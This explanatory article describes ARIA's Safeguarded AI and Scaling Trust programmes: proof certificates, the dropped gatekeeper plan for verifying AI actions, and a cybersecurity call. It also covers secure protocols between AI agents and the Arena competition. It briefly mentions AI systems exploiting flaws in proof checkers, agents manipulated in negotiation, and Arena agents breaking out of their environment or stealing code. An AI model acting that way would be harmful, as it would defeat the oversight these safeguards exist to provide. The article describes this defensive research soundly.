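# How ARIA's Trust Everything, Everywhere relates to its Safeguarded AI programme

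## How Safeguarded AI came to sit inside Trust Everything, Everywhere

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk scientific research. It groups its work into seven broad areas, which it calls opportunity spaces. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* page lists two programmes under one of them, Trust Everything, Everywhere. Safeguarded AI, which has £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, builds tools that AI systems can use to prove mathematically that software and machinery behave as intended. Scaling Trust, which has nearly £50m according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, seeks ways for AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf) to negotiate and deal with each other securely when neither side trusts the other.

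The two programmes have shared a space only since 3 August 2026. Safeguarded AI is more than a year older and began in its own space, Mathematics for Safe AI.

### ARIA, its spaces and its programmes

ARIA operates under a 2022 Act of Parliament that requires it to tolerate a high risk of failure. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports 86 staff and 15 programmes at the end of March 2026, and spending of £152.3m over the year, up from £30.7m the year before. ARIA makes its decisions independently, and in July 2026 its government sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

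ARIA hires scientists and engineers as Programme Directors, usually for three years with the possibility of two more. Each director chooses the projects in a programme, sets their technical goals and can cut any that are not working. ARIA calls the people and teams it pays "Creators". ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency deliberately keeps directors' terms short, a model it borrowed from the American defence research agency DARPA, and that it expects programmes to outlive the directors who start them.

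An opportunity space is a research area that, by ARIA's (2023) criteria, must be important if its premise is true, under-explored for its potential, and ripe for new people, ideas or money. A programme pursues one goal within that area and has a budget, a director and an end date. Safeguarded AI, for instance, started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. A space can also hold "opportunity seeds", grants of up to £500,000 for research that fits the area but belongs to no programme. ARIA funded 15 of these in Mathematics for Safe AI. Because ARIA funds research through programmes and seeds, it can redraw the spaces around them without changing any contracts.

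### Two kinds of guarantee

Both programmes aim at guarantees, and they use the word for different things.

Safeguarded AI works mainly with formal verification. Suppose a computer controls the valves of a water tank that must never hold more than ten metres of water. An engineer writes a world model, which here is an equation for how the level changes each minute given the valve settings and the largest inflow the pipes can deliver. The specification is a precise statement that the level never exceeds ten metres. A proof might then show that if the level is within the limit at one minute, the controller keeps it within the limit at the next, for any inflow the model allows. If the tank starts within the limit, it follows that the level stays there in every case the model allows, whereas testing would cover only the cases someone thought to try.

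A small, trusted program can check such a proof regardless of how it was produced, so an untrusted AI system can search for one. People still have to worry about everything the proof takes for granted. If a storm brings in more water than the model allows, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she wrote as the programme's director in May 2026, Nora Ammann argues that as machines take over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which humans have to audit carefully.

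Scaling Trust relies on cryptographic guarantees. When a seller's agent digitally signs an offer, it uses a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public number. Cryptographers usually can't prove outright that forgery is impossible. Instead, they use an argument called a reduction, which shows how any fast method of forging signatures could be turned into a fast method of solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no fast method of forgery exists. That the problem is hard is an assumption, supported mainly by the fact that capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

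Secure hardware relies on a different assumption. The chip hides a computation even from its owner and issues a signed statement of which program is running. That statement is trustworthy only if the chip's design has no flaw and the owner has not extracted its keys.

A verified controller meets its specification as long as the model used to verify it matches the real world. Cryptographic protocols limit what a dishonest party can do, provided the underlying computational problem remains hard to solve or the secure hardware isn't breached. Neither can replace the other. For example, a contract can be authentic and unforgeable even if the agent was very unwise to sign it.

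### Mathematics for Safe AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, was among ARIA's first Programme Directors, and ARIA published his opportunity space on 23 November 2023. Dalrymple (2023) wrote that there was no known technical solution for ensuring that powerful AI systems interact as intended with real-world systems and populations, and that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might provide one. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a version of the space's founding document, already referred readers to a first programme hypothesis.

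That hypothesis became the original Safeguarded AI thesis of early 2024. As Ammann later summarised it, the programme would show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows only AI actions that pass verification.

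### The original Trust Everything, Everywhere

The other line of work began later and addressed a different concern. ARIA released the first Trust Everything, Everywhere document in July 2025, according to the invitation to its *Trust Everything Everywhere* workshop that autumn. Alex Obadia, who joined with the second group of Programme Directors, leads the resulting programme. The work focused on the boundary between software and physical things, such as medicines printed from an online file, robots running errands, and experiments outsourced to an automated laboratory. Each of these involves what ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) calls a "trust overhead", the extra cost and delay of making sure that nobody is cheating. ARIA based the work on three core beliefs.

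1. **A new trust infrastructure will unlock the cyber-physical economy.** Encryption and digital signatures made possible a digital economy that ARIA puts at £24 trillion, but they stop at the edge of the physical world. A signature can show that the file for a medicine came from the right laboratory. It cannot show that the printed medicine matches the file.
2. **Formal security reasoning is the key to designing physical counterparts.** This means building a system so that no participant can deceive, steal from or abuse it, given stated assumptions. The assumptions need not concern hard computations. Quantum key distribution relies on a law of physics, that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The random imperfections of a silicon chip can serve as its fingerprint, and a message written into a strand of DNA can hide among irrelevant strands, so that an attacker would have to sequence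 the whole mixture.
3. **AI will make secure cyber-physical dealings accessible to everyone**, because AI systems will write a custom security protocol on the spot for each interaction.

In this scheme, AI helps by writing protocols, whereas Dalrymple saw it as the thing that needed a guarantee. The two documents still overlapped on one point. ARIA said that formal security remained under-explored outside computers because physical systems are hard to formalise and the link between digital and physical is hard to secure. Dalrymple's programme had already been paying mathematicians for a year to formalise physical systems.

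The document ended with a plan for a programme of between £10m and £100m. On 13 and 14 October 2025, ARIA held its workshop for experts from several fields to criticise possible directions. It published the first Scaling Trust thesis on 17 November. By then the emphasis had moved from printed medicines and DNA towards AI agents. In the thesis, ARIA envisaged many agents, each with private information and its own objectives, rather than one all-knowing AI. Trust was to come from secure hardware and programmable cryptography, which allows computation on hidden data. ARIA planned to pursue this through research grants and prize competitions.

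### A new director and a new thesis

Eleven days after that thesis, on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple announced that Safeguarded AI was dropping its work on specialised AI systems in favour of a broader set of proof tools. In the interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he was still Programme Director and Ammann was the programme's Technical Specialist. Ammann had taken over as Programme Director by 30 April 2026, when ARIA described the handover as recent and said Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. He stayed on as Technical Advisor.

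ARIA presented this as continuity, which was partly right. Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch, and ARIA told the Creators building the proof tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. But the wider programme changed under her. Her May 2026 thesis replaced the original and made cybersecurity the first field of application. She also replaced the early political aim with strengthening society's defences, because she thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

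In that thesis, Ammann still placed the programme in Mathematics for Safe AI. The new director, tools-first plan and turn to cybersecurity therefore came before Safeguarded AI moved and did not result from the merger.

### The merger of August 2026

On 3 August 2026 ARIA replaced its 14 opportunity spaces with seven. Kathleen Fisher, who had become chief executive in February, explained why the same day in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces: three years in*. She had seen directors "repeatedly converge on the same enabling technologies, engineering challenges and scientific capabilities", and areas that had looked separate turned out to be connected. Each new space is defined by the end state ARIA wants to reach, whereas an old one might have been defined by a discipline or technique. The new spaces are also wide enough for several directors to work side by side.

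Fisher also had a practical reason. New directors had been spending their first months defining a space before they could work on programmes in it. Applications for the third group of directors opened on 17 August. Because the spaces are fixed in advance, these directors can start on programmes from their first day.

Her claim of convergence is general, and she offered no example from Trust Everything, Everywhere, but the earlier documents contain some. The reading list in ARIA's 2025 document included work on proving theorems "in zero-knowledge", which means convincing someone that a valid proof exists without revealing the proof. In May 2026 Ammann said a company could use the same family of techniques to show a regulator that its system meets a specification without handing over confidential details. People on each side had begun to want the other's methods before anyone grouped the two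 together.

Fisher has also worked in this field herself. At DARPA she started and led HACMS, a programme on formally verified software. In its best-known test, according to ARIA, hackers tried and failed to take control of a helicopter in flight. On the day of the merger she said that if she were joining as a Programme Director, she would place her programme in Trust Everything, Everywhere. The remark comes from The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026), an article whose title suggests a critical view of the agency.

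The same article reported that the merged space had taken in a third space, Collective Flourishing, and ARIA's notice on Collective Flourishing confirms this. Wheeler (2025) had defined Collective Flourishing around tools that help large groups deliberate about complex problems and act on what they decide. The merged space has only two programmes because Collective Flourishing did not bring one. Nicole Wheeler was developing a programme, but in July 2026 ARIA reported that the work was paused while she was on extended leave.

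ARIA issued the merged space's document as version 2 of *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (Obadia and Ammann, 2026). It opens by calling trust "the bottleneck to collective flourishing", whereas the 2025 document opened with the gap between digital and physical. The new version asks for scientific, technological and institutional building blocks that let humans and machines thrive together. The phrase "collective flourishing" and the attention to institutions sound more like Wheeler's space than like the 2025 document.

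Passages that The Sociable quotes from the new description suggest the same. One expresses the belief that many hard trade-offs, such as security against freedom or openness against control, come from limits in current technology and institutions, and that better building blocks could ease them. Another sets the aim of letting "a plurality of minds coexist and thrive" and resisting centralised control. The article also lists verifiable gene editing and secure brain-to-brain communication among the space's interests. The 2025 document already included both as distant possibilities, so they did not come from the merger.

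For the people Safeguarded AI funds, the merger changed only which space the programme belongs to. Fisher wrote that every live programme and project "continues exactly as planned". In a notice on Dalrymple's original space, ARIA also says that the space's founding beliefs still hold, its remit continues in full, and the change affected no active funding. ARIA has kept to this since August. The programme's budget is £59m, as it was under Mathematics for Safe AI. In October ARIA announced eight cybersecurity projects worth £22m, which carry out the plan in Ammann's May thesis, and it now advertises rolling funding in both programmes on its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page.

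Any larger effect will be on future work. The remit of Mathematics for Safe AI remains open to new programmes and seeds, but whoever proposes the next one will do so inside a space that Obadia and Ammann defined together, where cryptographers and proof engineers already work.

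## How Safeguarded AI tries to prove that a system is safe

Researchers in Safeguarded AI follow a common method. They write a world model of a system and its surroundings, then a specification in the model's terms. An AI system searches for a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. A small program then checks the certificate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Ammann co-authored, describes the method in general form.

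### One proof from start to finish

Take the water tank again, this time with numbers. Every minute a fifth of the water drains out and some new water flows in, so the world model is:

next level = 0.8 × level + inflow

Levels are in metres. The model allows any inflow from 0 to 1 but doesn't assign probabilities to the values in that range. As before, the level must never go above 10.

Nobody can check this by following the tank minute by minute, because there is no last minute and the inflows can come in endlessly many sequences. A certificate gets round the problem. Here it can be a single number, 5, offered as a ceiling that the level never passes. The checker has to confirm three things:

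1. The tank starts at 5 or less.
2. From any level of 5 or less, the next level is also 5 or less. The worst case is a level of 5 with an inflow of 1, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.
3. The ceiling of 5 is below the limit of 10.

If all three hold, the tank never overflows in any case the model allows.

The AI system that proposed the number 5 plays no part in this check. If it had proposed 4, the checker would have calculated that 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2, which is more than 4, rejected the certificate and returned the counterexample, a level of 4 with an inflow of 1. Even a sabotaged AI system could at most waste computing time, because the checker would reject any false certificate as long as its arithmetic was correct.

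Realistic certificates work the same way on a larger scale. A barrier function, for instance, gives every state of a system a score, and the checker confirms that the score starts below zero, can never rise to zero, and is above zero in every unsafe state. For systems with randomness, a certificate can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. When a neural network controls something as complex as a power grid, writing such a function by hand is infeasible, so ARIA proposes training another neural network to serve as the certificate. Finding a certificate takes far more work than checking it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker for ordinary formal proofs takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

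People still have to trust those few hundred lines. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker gives AI models good feedback in training, because a model can cheat a set of tests more easily than a checker that requires correctness in every case. But in its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA warned that AI systems searching for proofs at scale will find any flaw in the checker, so it lists proof checkers among the software it wants verified.

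AI also helps to write the world models and specifications, and no program can check them against reality. Suppose a storm keeps the inflow to the tank at 3. Starting from 5, the level rises to 7, 8.6, 9.88 and then 10.9, so the tank overflows in the fourth minute even though the proof is valid.

A cautious engineer could have allowed for more water than she expected. A ceiling of 10 still works with inflows of up to 2, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this deliberate overestimate wherever it is feasible. But no proof exists if she allows for inflows above 2, because a steady inflow that large would flood the tank. She would then need a bigger tank or a wider drain.

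### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple first wanted to apply this method to the behaviour of AI systems. In ARIA's original thesis, he argued that the usual safety tests give little assurance. An evaluation uses a finite list of questions, and a user can always ask something else. Experts who attack a model to test it are more inventive, but they can't try everything either. He wanted a guarantee that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions.

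The gatekeeper was to have three AI components, each adapted from an existing frontier model. The first would work with human experts to write the world model and the specification. The specification might, for example, cap the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The second component would search for certificates. The third, a training process, would turn a powerful general model into a controller simple enough to verify. If this high-performing controller failed verification, a more conservative backup would take over.

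Dalrymple planned to demonstrate all this in at least one real industry. One candidate was balancing Britain's electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing at £7 billion for 2022/23.

The demonstration also had a political purpose, which Dalrymple explained with a simple game. Governments and companies must each decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems until the world is safe from rogue AI. If they expect a long wait with little profit meanwhile, nobody wants to cooperate. If the wait looks short enough and the profit large enough, the game becomes a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too. The thesis put the perceived wait at the time at 30 years of research and the perceived profit at 3% of that from unconstrained AI,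 and suggested that a successful programme could shift these perceptions to 13 years and 6%. The argument depends heavily on these figures, which were illustrative and came from a simplified model.

### What ARIA dropped

ARIA had set aside £18m for a single non-profit organisation to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning. According to its funding page, ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of them, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, so they did and put the £18m into tooling.

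In the following months ARIA also dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Projects from the first round continued, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before modelling how those chains behave. ARIA explained that it had hoped to show a much safer way of offering AI than the general-purpose chat interface. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA said had turned out to be false. Ammann's doubts about an international agreement also removed the plan's political purpose.

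After these changes, the programme still uses certificates, but mainly to verify what AI systems make, such as code, chip designs and control software. The gatekeeper would have verified an AI system's own behaviour. Verifying what AI systems make is more achievable, and a verified program is safe to use even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable, but this verification does not restrain that AI in its other work.

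### The toolkit

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 divides the tooling into four parts, all of which already had their funding by then.

Researchers in the theory part are looking for a common mathematical language for world models. Engineers describe circuits, epidemics and power grids in different formalisms, and describing a real system often takes several. The system may combine software that changes in steps with machinery that moves continuously, or known probabilities with quantities for which only the limits are known, like the tank's inflow. ARIA hopes that category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures combine, will let modellers join such pieces and reason about the whole. ARIA's most ambitious comparison is with the relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL.

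The infrastructure part is a kind of database for AI agents. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and could reject any new entry that lacked a valid proof. Many agents would work in parallel on their own copies, then merge their results. When a certificate failed, the database would keep the counterexample for the next attempt, as with the rejected ceiling of 4.

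ARIA also funds research on how people and AI systems can do this work together, including tools that show human auditors hidden assumptions and odd cases. The last part, sociotechnical integration, deals with questions that mathematics can't settle, such as who decides what level of risk is acceptable, and how people who didn't produce a proof can come to trust it.

Much of this depends on whether AI can be useful without being fully trustworthy, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions, writing that the benefit "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A checker protects against bad proofs, but not against an AI assistant suggesting a subtly weak specification that a tired engineer might miss.

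### Starting with cybersecurity

ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity on the grounds that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. A defender has to fix every vulnerability, while an attacker needs to find only one. But an attack that consists purely of sending data to a computer works by making code do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the code can do only what they intended, such an attack can't work. ARIA leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware, and cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

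Software also makes the world model easier to write. A program's model has to describe which inputs an attacker can send and how the processor executes instructions, whereas the tank's has to describe the weather and the pipes accurately. Modelling a program is still hard. ARIA points out that processor behaviour is often described only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that emerge when two manufacturers interpret them differently, and that a compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. It therefore wants proofs to cover the compiled program and eventually the hardware.

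The call opened on 20 May 2026 with £20m. ARIA planned to fund three to six Blue Teams, at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build and verify software. It also planned to fund one independent Red Team, at £2m to £3m, to attack the results. It expected a typical Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing.

Each sprint lasts eight weeks. A Blue Team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification, while the Red Team watches. The Red Team then has a week to break it. In the final week the Blue Team studies the attack report and agrees its next target with ARIA. ARIA expects the targets to become more ambitious as AI improves. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can inspect what was proved.

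In October, ARIA awarded £22m, slightly more than it had offered, for work ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It reviews further Blue Team proposals every quarter.

One of the call's example targets is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. A Blue Team would prove that no sequence of bytes from the network can open a session without a valid login. The proof would assume that the underlying encryption and operating system are correct.

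Another example is similar to the gatekeeper but smaller. Everything an AI system produces, from text to commands for other software, would have to pass through a chain of safety filters, and the proof would show that no output can bypass them. ARIA states explicitly that this guarantee is structural, meaning it ensures that every output gets checked but not that the filters can recognise a dangerous one.

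### What proofs cost

Proofs about real software are possible, as Fisher's HACMS programme showed when its verified helicopter withstood attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes the progress of that period partly to faster processors and better automation, and partly to developing code and proofs together instead of verifying existing code. That approach is harder to apply to critical infrastructure, which runs on old code that operators can rarely switch off. This helps explain why ARIA favours new components that operators can fit to existing systems.

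Proving software correct has taken a great deal of work. seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers proved it fully correct against its specification, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and around 100,000 lines of proof.

The programme is betting that AI will bring this down. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., September 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write a program and prove it correct when given only a formal specification. The benchmark contained 12,504 specifications in three systems. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier does much of the proving automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.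 The specifications were also already written, so the scores don't measure how well models can decide what to prove.

Work in 2026 has moved closer to real software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models for formal verification, uses the vericoding benchmark for breadth and adds a second benchmark, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in Lean. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

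That proof is about a whole, widely used library, and it also shows how much depends on the specification. A program that returned each file unchanged, without compressing it, would have the same property. The property also doesn't cover malicious files that no compressor produced, which a security team would worry about first.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to proving AI safe is that nobody can write a reliable model of the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to gather accurate enough data. Dickson added that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and urged extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal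 Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that the framework doesn't solve the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, treats these two critiques as the most substantial.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and answered that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, a guarantee proved with it holds in reality with a probability of at least 99.8% over a day, though only about 59% over a year. They also argued that an AI able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. They added that every approach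 to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes them explicit.

The argument from dangerous AI is the weakest of these. It suggests that an accurate model could exist inside a machine, but the method needs a model that people can audit, and the same paper acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The point about written assumptions is sound, but writing assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

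Monitoring is a more practical answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching a running system for signs that the model is wrong, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if they appear. In the tank, an inflow of 3 raises the level from 5 to 7 in the first minute, which should be impossible under the model. A monitor would detect this with more than two minutes left to close the inlet. This approach works when problems develop slowly and the system can reach a safe state. Many industrial systems meet these conditions, but it is less clear that an AI advising millions of people does.

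In a reply beneath *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a collaborator of Ben Goldhaber (another of the framework's co-authors) accepted most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed about what follows from them. The collaborator expected much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so the past record of formal methods might be a poor guide. The zlib result supports this view on how much effort proofs take, but it has no bearing on Dickson's main point about physics and biology. ARIA has postponed that dispute by turning to software, but the dispute will return if the programme moves on to energy, transport and medical devices, as Ammann intends.

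Incomplete specifications are as much a problem for software as for machinery. A specification for an AI adviser would need a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that any convenient proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. They propose using AI to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts conflict. They also recommend starting with narrow properties that engineers can state exactly, and the cybersecurity call starts with such properties.

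Even for those, ARIA warns that a specification may leave something out, the threat model may miss a real line of attack, and assumptions may fail once the software is in use. It is relying on infrastructure operators to help get the specifications right and on the Red Team to find what everyone missed. The Red Team has a better chance than an outside attacker because it sees each system being built. But if it finds nothing in its week, that is the same kind of evidence Dalrymple thought inadequate in 2024, when he wrote that expert attackers "cannot try everything".

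## How Scaling Trust tries to make dealings between AI agents secure

Suppose a buyer and a seller each use an AI agent to haggle over the price of a used desk. Each agent has its owner's price limit, which the other side would benefit from learning, and each has a reason to mislead the other. Even after they agree, the buyer might not pay or the seller might not deliver.

People handle these problems with lawyers, references and online marketplaces, all of which take time or money. Economists call the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a deal and enforcing it "Coasean transaction costs", and ARIA argues in its Scaling Trust thesis that AI is making them collapse. Deals now too small to be worth negotiating would become worthwhile. For example, a delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a few pence for polluting their street. Other deals would be of a new kind, such as one in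 which a lender proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history.

ARIA wants agents to make such agreements directly, because a company running a shared platform could set the rules and fees and see everything. The agents would need a security protocol, which is a fixed sequence of messages and checks that protects each side from the other.

### From a user's wishes to a protocol

ARIA divides the work into four components, shown here with the desk sale as an example.

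| Component | Input | Output | In the desk sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | The user's loosely stated wishes | A security policy | Pay up to £75 and keep that figure secret |
| Negotiation | Each agent's security policy | A shared policy | Hide both limits and charge the midpoint |
| Security reasoner | A security policy | A protocol | A way to compute the midpoint from hidden figures |
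| Report | A record of what happened | A short, convincing statement | Bought for £67.50 under the agreed protocol |

ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and the security reasoner. In a negotiation, the other side can write messages designed to manipulate an agent into abandoning its policy, so ARIA asks whether agents can safely negotiate in ordinary language or need a more restricted one.

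The security reasoner could first describe an ideal arrangement, in which a perfectly trustworthy go-between hears both limits in private and announces the midpoint. It would then find a cryptographic protocol that provably does the same job without the go-between, and finally write the code.

ARIA ranks this kind of reasoning in four levels: an assistant advises a human, an orchestrator applies known protocols, an engineer builds new ones, and a researcher discovers new cryptographic methods and new kinds of weakness. In November 2025 ARIA put AI at the first level, but that is out of date, at least for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack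 affected systems in use.

### When the answer gives away the secret

The buyer in the desk sale will pay up to £75 and the seller will take £60 or more. Their agents can find the midpoint without sending each other these limits.

Each agent splits its limit into two numbers, one of them random, that add up to the limit once any thousands are dropped. The buyer's agent splits 75 into 412 and 663, which add up to 1,075. It keeps 412 and sends 663. The seller's agent splits 60 into 772 and 288, keeps 772 and sends 288. Neither agent can work out the other's limit from the single number it receives.

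Each agent then adds up the two numbers it holds. The buyer's agent gets 412 + 288 = 700. The seller's agent gets 663 + 772 = 1,435, or 435 after dropping the thousand. They exchange these totals, which add up to 1,135, or 135 after dropping the thousand. The price is half of that, £67.50. A full protocol would also have to check that the limits overlap and stop either agent from changing its total after seeing the other's.

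The protocol reveals only the midpoint, but each agent can combine that with its own limit to work out the other's. The buyer's agent, whose limit is 75, can compute the seller's limit as 2 × 67.50 − 75 = 60. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because even a perfectly trustworthy go-between would have given away both limits by announcing the midpoint. The fault is in the security policy, which required the protocol to output the midpoint.

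The midpoint rule also rewards lying. If the buyer's agent enters £65 instead of £75, the price falls to £62.50.

Under a different policy, the protocol could fix both problems by drawing a random price and revealing only whether both limits allow it. If it draws £68, the sale goes ahead and the buyer learns only that the seller would accept £68 or less. Lying about the limit can't improve the price, because the limits don't affect the draw. However, a price drawn evenly from between £50 and £100 falls between the two limits only 30% of the time, so most attempts would fail even though both sides want to trade. Drawing again after each failure would gradually reveal the limits. Someone has to decide how to balance privacy against lost sales, because a security proof can't determine which matters more.

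### Cryptography or secure hardware

Splitting the numbers so that the agents can compute on hidden data is a simple case of programmable cryptography. Other methods can prove that someone carried out a computation correctly, or commit an agent to a future action. Programmable cryptography requires a lot of computation, and ARIA still considers it impractical for many applications, despite a decade of investment driven largely by cryptocurrency.

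With secure hardware, both agents would check the chip's signed statement of which program it is running, then send the chip their limits. This is practical today, but the guarantee is weaker. ARIA's reading list includes research on extracting secrets from a chip's memory with an ion beam.

ARIA proposes using secure hardware when the stakes are low, and programmable cryptography when the stakes are higher and the computation is either light or worth the overhead. This division is sensible, but neither method yet works well when the stakes are high and the computation is heavy, as when two companies want to run a large AI model on their combined trade secrets.

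### When the mathematics is weaker than expected

Splitting the limits into random numbers hides them from the other agent without relying on any hard mathematical problem, but it doesn't hide them from an eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who read every message would see 663, 288 and the totals 700 and 435. They could subtract 288 from 700 to get 412, then add 663 to get 1,075, which gives the buyer's limit of 75 once the thousand is dropped. The agents therefore need an encrypted connection, and encryption on the internet generally does depend on problems that experts believe are hard.

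AI is now testing such beliefs. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

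Outsiders can't tell from this whether any tool that Scaling Trust depends on is affected.

A separate discovery does concern the post-quantum standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported on four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of that family of methods. The attack is far from practical because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

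Agents that assemble a protocol for each deal could in principle stop using an algorithm as soon as someone announces a weakness in it, but this wouldn't protect messages they had already sent. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted negotiation today and read it when the encryption fails. That matters a great deal if the negotiation involves medical records, though little if it is only about a desk.

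### The three tracks and the Arena

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the programme into three tracks. The first is the Arena, a public competition for agents. In the second, tooling, teams receive between £200,000 and £2m each to build open-source agents and components. The third is fundamental research, with about £2m to £3m for each of three research centres and smaller grants for exploratory projects. ARIA wants toolmakers to build on the research, competitors to attack the tools, and researchers to draw new questions from the failures.

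According to ARIA, the Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It originally planned to open the space in 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

Agents in a challenge receive a task and a security policy. ARIA plans to score them on how well they complete the task (utility) and how well they keep to the policy (security). It wants both scores because, according to its *Request for Proposal* (2026), an agent that never deals with anyone leaks nothing but is useless, while most current agents are useful but insecure. Red teams will enter agents whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. ARIA set aside an initial £8m for prizes, with a provisional £1m grand prize each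 season. Winners must publish their agents to collect.

In one proposed challenge, two agents hold private lists and earn points for finding the items that appear on both. They lose if either learns anything else about the other's list. Nobody tells them to use cryptography, so they have to discover that they need it.

AI systems may struggle to do well in business even without red teams. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Of the businesses Andon Labs displays, one selling same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business had made four sales and lost $177.

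The security score will depend heavily on how ARIA words the policies. If a policy only banned an agent from sending its limit to anyone, an agent using the midpoint rule would pass, so the policy also has to cover what others can work out from the result. ARIA also expects malicious agents to target the Arena itself by trying to break out of their test environment, steal competitors' code or flood the leaderboard with fake entrants.

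Even secure tools might go unused. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a Schmidt Sciences funding call partly inspired by ARIA's thesis, warns that protocols for AI agents are already spreading fast and tend to be built for utility ahead of security. It adds that digital infrastructure is hard to replace once people depend on it. Schmidt Sciences is therefore funding work to strengthen existing protocols. ARIA is funding new tools and doesn't expect to open its main call for work on adoption until mid-2027.

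### From competitions to proofs

A competition can show that an agent withstood particular attackers. In the research track, ARIA wants something closer to cryptography's precise definitions of security and proofs that systems meet them.

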